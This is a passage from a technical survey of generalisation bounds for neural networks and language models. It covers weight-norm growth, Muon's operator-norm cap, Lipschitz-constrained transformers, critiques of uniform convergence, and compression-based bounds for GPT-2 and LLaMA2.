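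True normalisation lengthens short vectors, and an error $\eta$ in a vector of length $r$ can become an error of up to about $\eta/r$. A valid worst-case calculation would have to include these lengths, and $a$ would then cancel. Sakai and Imaizumi note that extending their analysis to normalisation layers would need extra control over how errors spread.

### Do the norms stay small during training?

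The same symmetry pushes the weights up. Let $\theta$ contain all the entries that we just rescaled. The loss doesn't change when we multiply $\theta$ by a number, so its gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $\theta$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and no weight decay therefore gives

$$\|\theta-\eta g\|^2=\|\theta\|^2+\eta^2\|g\|^2,$$

so the overall norm of these weights can only grow. The growth slows down because the gradient shrinks in inverse proportion to the weights. If nothing else changed, the norm would grow as the fourth root of the number of steps.

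In 2021, William Merrill and colleagues documented norm growth in transformer language models, including Google's T5 during pretraining. They argued that growing weights push a network towards saturated functions, such as attention that falls entirely on the highest-scoring tokens. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) assumes that norms grow steadily without weight decay, because researchers widely observe this. It derives that the relative sizes of each matrix's singular values eventually settle, because updates of bounded size change the weights proportionally less as they grow.

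The growth is uneven. According to *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints*, early in training the largest singular value rises rapidly relative to the others in the attention output matrix and the feed-forward down-projection, the two kinds of matrix that write into the residual stream. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined 11 trained GPT-2-type models and found that the Frobenius norms of these two kinds of matrix rise almost linearly with depth. This may be because later blocks add to a longer vector and need larger outputs to have the same effect. In the language models Phi-2 and GPT-J, however, *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) found that the norms of most types of matrix hardly change from layer to layer.

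The largest singular value can also be a poor guide to the rest of the matrix. The weight matrices in Phi-2 and GPT-J generally have a small stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm. Yet *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), which tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer model over 30,000 training steps, found that 99 per cent of the sum of squared singular values was spread over about 590 directions at the start and still over 550 to 575 at the end.

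The two findings are compatible. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 767 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 8.7, but it takes 760 of its singular values to account for 99 per cent of the sum of the squared singular values. Reducing the largest singular value from 10 to 1 would lower the operator norm tenfold but the Frobenius norm by only 6 per cent. For a spectrum of this shape, limiting the operator norm would greatly reduce the propagation factor without making the matrices much easier to cover.

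### How the Muon optimiser caps the operator norm

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Muon, a recent alternative to the standard AdamW, modifies each update matrix so that all its singular values are close to 1. Decoupled weight decay with strength $\lambda$ also shrinks the weights a little at every step (this $\lambda$ is not the Lipschitz constant of the activation). With learning rate $\eta$, a step is

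$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t-\eta U_t,\qquad \|U_t\|_2\le1.$$

The operator norm of a sum is at most the sum of the operator norms, so

$$\|W_{t+1}\|_2-\frac1\lambda\le(1-\eta\lambda)\Big(\|W_t\|_2-\frac1\lambda\Big).$$

If the norm starts below $1/\lambda$, it stays there, and if it starts above, the excess shrinks at every step. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Thomas Pethick and colleagues, and add the condition that Muon's approximate method never produces singular values above 1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* reaches the related conclusion that Muon with decoupled weight decay implicitly solves an optimisation problem with a limit on the operator norm.

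AdamW has no comparable cap. Its updates have entries of size about 1 before multiplication by the learning rate. A $768\times768$ matrix with such entries has an operator norm of about 55 if their signs are random, and up to 768 if the signs form a rank-one pattern.

Muon with weight decay therefore keeps a transformer inside a parameter class that we can write down before training, as the theorems require. But the class is large. With $\lambda=0.01$, the cap on each operator norm is 100, and a 12-block network with every query, key, value and feed-forward matrix at the cap has a worst-case factor of about $10^{103}$. A $768\times768$ matrix within the cap can have a Frobenius norm of 2,770. As shown earlier, limiting only the operator norms gives a parameter-counting bound, in which the cap appears only inside a logarithm.

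### Do the bounds make a case for weight decay?

In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer Channel Decoders*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study transformers that correct transmission errors in coded messages. They conclude that their bound justifies limiting the operator norm of the embedding matrix through weight decay or spectral normalisation, which divides a matrix by its operator norm.

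Their bound counts parameters. For one attention layer, its main term is

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\big(T+(2u+2)d^2\big)\,\ln\!\big(18\sqrt{nd}\,B\,T^2\big)}{n}},$$

where $u$ is the width of the feed-forward step relative to $d$, and $B$ is a product of powers of the limits on the weights and inputs. Their experiments use $d=32$, 12,800 training examples and a code for which $T=192$. With $u=1$ and $B=1$, the term is about 31, although the gap in the bit error rate can't exceed 1. Halving the norm of the embedding matrix halves the length of the inputs, whose cube appears in $B$, and lowers the term to about 29. Halving every limit on the weights at the same time lowers it to about 22. The experiments vary the depth and the length of the code but not the weight decay, so they don't test the recommendation.

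Norm-based bounds respond more strongly to smaller norms than parameter-counting bounds do. Trauger and Tewari count this in favour of norm-based bounds, because parameter-counting bounds can't benefit fully from training's tendency to find small weights. Lowering every operator norm from 2 to 1 in a 12-block network reduces the worst-case factor by $2\times10^{10}$.

But in a network with normalisation layers, part of any such reduction has no effect on predictions. Weight decay that shrinks all the writing matrices and the starting vectors by the same factor would reduce the bound but leave the gap unchanged. Weight decay isn't necessary for good generalisation either, since the Inception network described earlier did well on new pictures without it.

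Weight decay may still help for reasons these bounds don't capture. For instance, it can change the shape of the spectrum. In a small network with two hidden layers of 10 units, *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* found that stronger weight decay lowered the stable rank.

### Training transformers with a fixed Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues tested what happens when training enforces limits on the weight norms. To get a known upper limit on how much the output can change with the input, they removed or changed the parts of the transformer that have no such limit. They took out layer normalisation, divided attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$, replaced the ordinary residual connection with a weighted average, and rescaled the activation function. After every training step they pushed the norms of the weight matrices back below a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$,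 using a rescaled operator norm that measures the length of a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

They tried several ways of forcing the norms down, including spectral normalisation, which divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Their own method, spectral soft cap, approximately clips the singular values that are too large and leaves the small ones nearly unchanged. In 2,400 runs on small networks, Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound.

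The main test used a model with 145 million weights on the NanoGPT speedrun, a competitive benchmark for training a small GPT-2-like model on internet text as quickly as possible. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly on held-out text.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Validation loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline, no limits | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
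| New architecture, no limits | none | 0.7 billion | training diverged | – | – |
| $\sigma_{\max}=1$, spectral normalisation | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| $\sigma_{\max}=8$, soft cap | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| $\sigma_{\max}=16$, spectral normalisation | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

A model with a small Lipschitz bound trained stably but predicted poorly. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the bound to $10^{264}$ and use four times as much training text. If we put $10^{264}$ in place of $C^L$ in the calculation at the start of this section, the bound on the gap requires $10^{528}$ sequences.

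The earlier formula gives a much smaller number. With every query, key, value and feed-forward norm equal to 16, its propagation factor is about 262,000 per block, or $10^{65}$ over 12 blocks. Newhouse and colleagues get a larger number because, without normalisation layers, the worst-case length of the token vectors also grows from block to block, and longer vectors make attention more sensitive.

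The actual vectors did not grow in this way. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation (an entry of a vector inside the network) was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that the model operates far from its worst case.

The Lipschitz bounds have changed between versions. Newhouse's MIT thesis, *Duality, Weight Decay, and Metrized Deep Learning* (May 2025), reports bounds of 4 for the Shakespeare model described below, 600 for the 21 per cent model and $10^{274}$ for the one that matched the baseline. The July 2025 paper reports 2, 10 and $10^{264}$ at the same accuracies.

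Transformers with small Lipschitz bounds performed well on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text. One with 2 million weights and a bound below 2 reached 60 per cent accuracy and a validation loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. The best run had a loss of 1.20 and a bound of about 6. The comparison favours the new model, because the baseline used AdamW and, according to Newhouse and colleagues, may not be carefully tuned. Even on this task, they had to raise $\sigma_{\max}$ to about 2.

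### Stability, robustness and generalisation are different gains

The evidence is clearest for stability. The modified 145-million-weight model trained normally with limits on its weights but diverged without them. *Learning in Transformers under Spectral Constraints* also finds that early spikes in the largest singular values slow training and that Muon suppresses these spikes.

The evidence for robustness comes from simple feed-forward networks trained on CIFAR-10 images. Newhouse and colleagues compared two networks with a test accuracy of about 45 per cent. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, and the other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8. They then made small changes to 2,000 test images to cause mistakes. The first network's accuracy fell more slowly as the changes grew.

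A Lipschitz bound guarantees robustness without reference to training data. Converted to Euclidean lengths, with 3,072 input numbers and 10 output scores, the two bounds are about 0.87 and 435. If the correct category leads by 1, no change to the input shorter than about 0.8 can alter the first network's prediction. For the second network, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than about 0.0016. This comparison assumes equal leads, but the second network was more confident on unaltered pictures.

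Showing a gain in generalisation requires measuring the generalisation gap, because a lower validation loss can also come from a better fit to the training data. Newhouse and colleagues report validation results for their language models but no gaps. They suggest that the better losses on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare may reflect faster training. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* also reports better validation loss in language-model pretraining when the optimiser limits the operator norm of each update.

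*LipsFormer*, a 2023 design for image-recognition transformers, was claimed to generalise better. It reached 81.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after 100 passes through the data, more than a comparable standard model reached after 300. But Newhouse and colleagues note that the design doesn't limit the weight matrices during training, and they calculated a Lipschitz bound of $10^{130}$ for a language model they trained with it. Its accuracy on images is therefore also weak evidence that a small Lipschitz constant helps generalisation.

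Large-scale pretraining is also a poor setting for measuring how norm limits affect generalisation. If a model sees each text only once, every new batch is unseen data, so the generalisation gap is close to zero with or without them. A better test would be to train the same model on a small data set for many passes, with several values of $\sigma_{\max}$, and compare the gaps at equal training loss.

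## Can any norm-based bound explain why trained networks generalise?

No norm-based bound has yet explained why trained deep networks generalise. Better constants would not be enough, because some of the bounds grow with more training data, and their norms often rank trained networks in the wrong order. For some simple problems, every uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous. But in linear regression with Gaussian data, a norm-based bound is almost exact.

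### Bounds that grow as data is added

A vacuous bound can still be informative if it falls when the generalisation gap falls. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether bounds do this as the training set grows. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on handwritten digits from MNIST, updating the weights after every image. To make networks trained on different amounts of data comparable, they stopped each run once the network classified 99 per cent of the training images correctly with a margin of at least 10.

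| Quantity | Dependence on $n$ | Change with 16 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $n^{-0.43}$ | falls 3.3-fold |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least $n^{0.4}$ | rises 3-fold |
| Product of the operator norms | about $n$ | rises 16-fold |
| Bound of Bartlett and colleagues, and a similar later one | at least $n^{0.68}$ | rises 6.6-fold |

The bounds contain a factor of $1/\sqrt n$, which falls fourfold when $n$ grows 16-fold. Since the bounds rose 6.6-fold, the norms in the numerator must have grown 26-fold. A parameter-counting bound would at least have fallen as $n$ grew.

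The effect depends on the training method. Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) compared 24 measures on image classifiers in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, and most of the measures correctly fell as the training set grew. The exceptions, such as some measures based on Frobenius norms, occurred mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

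### An example where every uniform bound fails

Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence itself. In their main example, each input has a signal part $x_1$ with a few coordinates and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. The label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$. The noise carries no information about the label. Its coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance $32/D$, so $x_2$ has a squared length of about 32.

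The classifier is linear, $h(x)=w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$, and its answer is the sign of $h(x)$. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step per example to increase $y\,h(x)$, which gives

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The first part is the correct rule, and the second is a sum of the noise in the training inputs. The signal always contributes $4n\|u\|^2=4$ to $y\,h(x)$. The noise contribution depends on whether $x$ is a training input. The table shows the result for $n=1{,}000$ and $D=1{,}000{,}000$.

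| Input | Signal | Noise | $y\,h(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 4 | $0\pm1$ | about 4 |
| Training input | 4 | $32\pm1$ | about 36 |
| Training input with $x_2$ replaced by $-x_2$ | 4 | $-32\pm1$ | about $-28$ |

The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. But if we reverse the noise in all the training inputs, it misclassifies every one of them.

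Let $S$ be the training sample and $S'$ the same sample with the noise reversed. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is just as likely to occur as $S$. A uniform convergence bound with $\delta=0.05$ may ignore 5 per cent of all samples. For every other sample, it must hold for all the classifiers in the class. There are four ways in which a particular $S$ could fail to cause trouble:

1. The bound ignores $S$.
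2. The bound ignores $S'$.
3. The classifier trained on $S$ has an expected error above some small $\varepsilon$.
4. That classifier gets some input in $S'$ right.

Each of the first two events has a probability of at most 5 per cent, and so does each of the last two if $D$ is large enough. At least 80 per cent of samples therefore avoid all four. For any such sample, the bound must cover a classifier with an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$ together with a sample on which its error is 1, so the bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

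This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training can return and that have an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$. A tighter norm limit can't help, because a smaller class would leave out the classifiers we want to explain. The usual norm bound for linear classifiers fails in the same way. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the bound is

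$$\frac{2\cdot 6\sqrt n\cdot5.7}{36\sqrt n}\approx1.9$$

for every $n$. The growing norm exactly cancels the factor $1/\sqrt n$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained neural network. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting sample is again as likely as the original, but the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that gradient training generally finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions rarely affect new data, but a uniform bound has to account for them.

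### What the example leaves open

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that uniform convergence may still work if training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. This exception doesn't cover networks that generalise well without any regularisation, such as the Inception network trained without weight decay.

Second, the argument relies on a two-sided bound. A guarantee just requires that the expected loss isn't much higher than the training loss, and on $S'$ it is much lower. A one-sided bound for the classifiers in the example would be at most $\varepsilon$, but only because we chose the class to contain classifiers with small expected error. To explain anything, a one-sided bound would have to start from a property that we can check on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter note that existing techniques give two-sided bounds, and prove that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which are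 normally stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous here.

### First reply: bound a simpler model instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a surrogate, a simpler model $q$ that behaves like the trained model $h$. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$R(h)-\hat R_n(h)=\underbrace{R(h)-R(q)}_{\text{same on new data?}}+\underbrace{R(q)-\hat R_n(q)}_{\text{gap of the surrogate}}+\underbrace{\hat R_n(q)-\hat R_n(h)}_{\text{same on training data?}}$$

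Uniform convergence only has to control the middle part. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a natural surrogate is the classifier with $w_2$ set to zero. It has few weights, so its gap is small. The noise calculation above shows that $h$ and $q$ make nearly the same predictions on new data.

Negrea and colleagues analyse linear regression with more coefficients than examples. The trained model is the coefficient vector of smallest Euclidean norm that fits the training data exactly, including the label noise. They prove that no uniform bound can describe its gap properly. As a surrogate, they use the same method's fit to noiseless labels. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and the inputs satisfy certain conditions, the first two parts of the gap tend to zero and the third tends to $\sigma^2$. The trained model's expected loss is then close to $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible value.

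The proof succeeds, but uniform convergence establishes only part of the result. The proof also needs a separate argument that the memorised noise does no harm on new data. We can't compute the surrogate for a real network, because it requires noise-free labels, which nobody has in practice.

### Second reply: count only models that fit the data

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, point out that the surrogate argument doesn't show that a small norm is what matters. They prove a bound that does, for the same regression problem with Gaussian inputs. Following an earlier suggestion by Lijia Zhou and colleagues, they ask for a uniform bound only over interpolators, the models that fit the training data exactly. Let $V$ be the total variance of the inputs, leaving out a few strong directions (few compared with $n$). With high probability, every interpolator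 $w$ of length at most $B$ satisfies

$$R(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2V}{n},$$

where $\gamma$ becomes small as $n$ grows, provided that the remaining variance is spread over many directions. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument doesn't apply to a bound of this kind. Their classifier gets all of $S'$ wrong, so it isn't an interpolator of $S'$, and the bound needn't hold for that pair.

We also need to know how long the shortest interpolator is. If $w^*$ is the true coefficient vector, its length is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/V}$, where the second term is the cost of fitting the noise. With this as $B$, the bound becomes

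$$R(w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{V/n}\Big)^2.$$

For $\sigma=1$, $\|w^*\|=1$ and $V=100$, the results are as follows:

| Examples | Length of the shortest interpolator, at most | Bound on expected loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 | 1.21 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 101 | 1.02 | 1 |

The norm grows about ninefold, but the bound still approaches the true value. So growing norms don't by themselves make a bound useless, as long as the theorem has exactly the right constant. If the proof lost a factor of 2, the bound would be near 2 however much data we had.

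The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, although Koehler and colleagues know of no reason why the result should fail more widely. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the replies to Nagarajan and Kolter need either a surrogate model or a restricted problem. Even a perfect language model can't predict every next token, and models trained on large amounts of text don't fit it exactly, so a bound for interpolators wouldn't apply to them.

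### Why a bound needs assumptions about the data or the training

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that no bound that depends only on the class, the trained function and the training sample can be tight for all data sources and all training methods.

Suppose there are $d$ equally likely inputs, the class can label them in every possible way, and the sample contains at most $d/2$ of them. We see a trained function $h$ that fits the sample. There are two ways in which this could have come about:

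- The training method always returns $h$ when $h$ fits the data, and $h$ happens to be the truth. The expected error is 0.
- The training method picked one of the labellings that fit at random, and the truth is another of them. As with the birthday rules, its expected error is then about one quarter or more on average.

The bound has the same value in both cases, so it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. The theorem applies to any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples, whatever the architecture, so it covers transformers too.

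Knowing the training method helps, but there is still a trade-off between learning some functions well and being able to estimate the error. Gastpar and colleagues consider generalised parities, which add up some of the input numbers and take the remainder after division by 11. They study methods that prefer some of these functions and learn them well. If the true function is not a preferred one, the method may still find a preferred function that fits the sample but is wrong on 10 of 11 inputs. No estimate based on the sample and the method can come within 0.45 of the true error more than 60 per cent of the time, and a coin toss achieves 50 per cent.

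The theorem doesn't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network. Gastpar and colleagues say that researchers disagree about which published bounds it covers, and that one could argue that a bound doesn't have to be tight in every case. A norm bound is loose when the network has learned the correct function and that function needs large weights. This looseness would be acceptable if training on natural data produced small norms whenever it produced good models. Whether it does is an empirical question.

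### Do smaller norms go with smaller gaps?

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Repeated runs and a second data set brought the total above 10,000. They trained each network until its training loss reached 0.01, so that differences in test error reflected differences in the gap between training and test error.

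They then computed about 40 measures for each network and checked whether each measure ranked the networks in the same order as the gap did. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree completely and $-1$ if one is the reverse of the other. The last column compares only networks that differ in depth.

| Measure | All networks | Depth only |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on the product of operator norms | $-0.54$ | $-0.91$ |
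| Distance of the weights from their starting values | $-0.26$ | $0.53$ |
| Number of weights | $-0.18$ | $-0.91$ |
| Frobenius norm of all weights | $0.07$ | $0.33$ |
| Path norm | $0.37$ | $0.93$ |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | $0.48$ | $0.82$ |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | $0.71$ | $0.72$ |

The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path through the network. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10 per cent.

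A correlation of $-0.54$ means that the operator-norm measure put about 77 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Deeper networks generalised better in this experiment, but a product over layers tends to grow with each layer, so the measure did no better than counting weights when depth varied. Its correlation also had the wrong sign for each of the other six settings. For example, more dropout usually narrowed the generalisation gap but increased the norms.

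Dziugaite and colleagues applied a stricter test. They compared networks that differed in only one setting and recorded how often each measure ranked them in the wrong order. For each of the 24 measures, they found at least one comparison that it ranked wrongly with every random seed. A measure fails this test if it fails a single comparison, so the result doesn't show that the measures are useless, and norm-based measures did better than the others when only the learning rate changed. But the measures based on the product of operator norms also did poorly on average.

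Even a good correlation wouldn't show that small norms cause good generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with support vector machines, which are linear classifiers with the shortest weight vector that achieves a fixed margin. A bound based on that length can be accurate, but doubling the weights after training changes the bound without changing the error rate. The norm depends on the data and the training method, and it can predict the error only while the method stays the same.

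Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, show that simply changing the optimiser or learning rate can break this relationship. They trained a convolutional network on pictures of clothing and measured its path norm, the best norm measure in the table above. With stochastic gradient descent, the path norm was about $10^5$ on small training sets and fell as the data grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and had no steady trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it was again above $10^5$. The test error hardly changed between these settings. They also prove that, in networks with normalisation, raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay can make the weights far larger while keeping the predictions identical at every step.

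One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser affects which function a network learns. Zhang and Louis agree, but only when changing the optimiser changes the network's predictions.

The weights contain information about accuracy. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), predictors that used simple statistics of the weights ranked convolutional networks by accuracy with an $R^2$ above 0.98. But researchers had to fit these predictors to thousands of networks with known accuracy. The predictors give no guarantee and don't explain why a network generalises.

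### Evidence from transformers

The experiments above used fully connected or convolutional networks. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) reports a much smaller comparison for transformers, based on the norms of published models and no training or test data. It averages the logarithm of the norm over each model's weight matrices. The last column multiplies that average by the number of matrices, which gives roughly the logarithm of the product of the norms.

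| Model | Matrices | Average log Frobenius norm | Average log operator norm | Log of the product of operator norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 49 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 84 |
| GPT-2 small | 49 | 2.04 | 2.54 | 124 |
| GPT-2 medium | 98 | 2.08 | 2.58 | 253 |
| GPT-2 large | 146 | 1.85 | 1.99 | 291 |
| GPT-2 XL | 194 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 372 |

(The two averages must be on different scales, because a Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm of the same matrix.)

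From GPT-2 medium to XL, the models get better and their average operator norm falls, as a norm-based explanation would predict. But GPT-2 small has larger norms than GPT, even though the two have the same number of layers and GPT-2 small is much better, having learned from more and better text. Martin and colleagues found that poorly trained models often have some matrices with unusually small norms, so a small norm can indicate a problem.

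The norm-based theorems contain a product over the blocks, and the last column rises throughout the GPT-2 series. Averaging may also explain why Martin and colleagues got much better results for image classifiers than Jiang and colleagues. In four series of 4 to 19 models each, a lower average operator norm went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations between $-0.79$ and $-1$. Averaging removes the automatic growth with depth, but no theorem shows that the gap depends on the average.

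Five language models are too few to settle the question, especially since their size and training data varied together. The comparison is also of the models' quality, not their generalisation gaps.

### Where norm limits remain useful

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) calls uniform convergence bounds vacuous at practical scale. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) cites Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to such bounds, but still limits a product of norms to study how fast the error falls in networks with far more weights than examples. The two positions are compatible, because Nagarajan and Kolter's argument leaves room for explicit regularisation, such as a norm limit fixed before training. Their compatibility doesn't show that ordinary training, without such a limit, ends up in a class small enough for the theorem to be informative.

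*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) combines sharpness with a measure of how simple the target function is. It suggests starting from a known transformer construction for a task and calculating how the sharpness of its loss depends on the task's difficulty. A bound derived this way would make assumptions about the data source, as Gastpar and colleagues recommend, but it would apply only to tasks with a known construction.

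## Which bounds give informative numbers for language models?

Bounds based on the number of bits needed to store a model have given informative numbers for language models with up to 70 billion weights. These bounds apply to a compressed copy of the model, and the tightest ones limit its loss only on new continuations of text from the training data. Bounds based on flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the weights do, have so far covered only very small transformers on artificial tasks.

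### Paying for bits instead of norms

The finite-class bound gave every function the same share of the failure probability $\delta$, but the shares don't have to be equal. Suppose we assign each model $h$ a positive number $\pi(h)$ before seeing the data, and these numbers add up to at most 1. If we allow $h$ a failure probability of $\delta\pi(h)$, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

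$$R(h)\le\hat R_n(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the length of the interval that contains the losses.

A code that assigns each model a string of bits provides such numbers. If no string is the beginning of another, we can set $\pi(h)=2^{-k}$ for a model with a $k$-bit string. Then $\ln(1/\pi(h))=k\ln2$, which does not depend on weight norms. For an error rate, where $\Delta=1$, the last term is below 1 only if storing the model takes fewer than about 2.9 bits per training example.

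We must fix the code in advance, but we can use any training method to look for a model with a short string. The bound also separates real labels from random ones. Strings shorter than $n-j$ bits can reproduce fewer than one in $2^j$ of the possible yes-or-no labellings of $n$ examples. A network that fits $n$ random labels therefore almost certainly needs about $n$ bits, so the bound on its error rate is about 0.59, while the true error rate is 0.5.

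A PAC-Bayes bound extends this idea to a distribution $Q$ over models. It replaces $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior $\pi$ to $Q$, which measures how much $Q$ differs from $\pi$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on a single model $h$, the divergence equals $\ln(1/\pi(h))$.

### Documents as examples

Language models add two complications, because their loss is unbounded and the tokens in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) handles the dependence by treating each document as one example. To limit the loss, it mixes the model's predictions with a uniform guess over all $K$ tokens, so that a token with probability $p$ gets $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha/K$. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss on any token is at most about 18.9 bits, and the mixing raises it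 by at most about 0.15 bits.

The SubLoRA compression method starts from random weights and requires the change to each weight matrix during training to be a product of two thin matrices. A fixed random projection computes the entries of these thin matrices from a much shorter list of numbers. A random seed reproduces the starting weights and the projection, so the encoding only has to store the short list, with each number rounded to one of a few levels.

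GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, was trained on OpenWebText, a 9-billion-token collection of web pages. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Bound on the loss, bits per token | Validation loss | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.4% |
| Thin matrices only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random projection only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.5% |
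| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |

The bound for the SubLoRA model is only 1.6 bits above its measured loss, but the model is poor and often writes ungrammatical text. The normally trained model predicts far better, but its bound is vacuous.

The method also gave bounds of 11.95 to 12.10 bits for four larger models with up to 849 million weights. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise better, but the differences are small and the bounds on the error rate show no trend with size. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence had a clearer effect, worsening the bounds and making the one on the error rate vacuous. The bound thus depends on structure in the text, unlike any bound for a whole architecture.

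### Tokens as examples

A training collection has far more tokens than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, use every token as an example without assuming that tokens are independent. For each token, the difference between the model's loss and its expected value given the preceding text is zero on average, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality limits sums of such differences much as Hoeffding's inequality limits sums of independent ones, so a bound of the same form holds with the number of tokens $N$ in place of $n$.

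However, the guarantee is weaker. The bound limits the expected loss when we keep every context in the training data and redraw only the next token, so it doesn't cover new contexts. In the earlier birthday example, the ID number is the context and the answer is the next token. A rule that memorises the training students has no loss on their ID numbers, however often we redraw the answer, but it fails on other students.

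Lotfi and colleagues reply that text is less predictable than this. They used a language model to estimate the spread of possible next tokens after training contexts and found it large, especially at the beginning of a text. They also estimated the quantity in the bound for four sizes of GPT-2, and it had a 97.9 per cent correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks. But with only four models, any measure that improves steadily with size would correlate well.

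With so many more examples, the models need much less compression, and rounding the weights of existing models after training is enough. The GPT-2 rows below use OpenWebText. The LLaMA2 rows use 2 bits per weight and Amber, a collection of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Rounded model | Weights per token | Bound on the loss, bits per token | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.014 | 7.61 | 74.8% |
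| GPT-2, 774 million | 0.086 | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 0.006 | 4.28 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 0.011 | 4.52 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 0.058 | 6.14 | 56.2% |

(The paper's main text gives 6.39 bits for the largest model, which matches the appendix's figure for the chat version.) All these bounds are informative, and the rounded GPT-2 small generates fluent text. The bounds apply to the rounded models with smoothed predictions, not to the originals.

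Storing the weights adds about 6 percentage points to the error bound for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. If we subtract these amounts, the larger model has the lower error, even though its bound is worse.

### More tokens than weights

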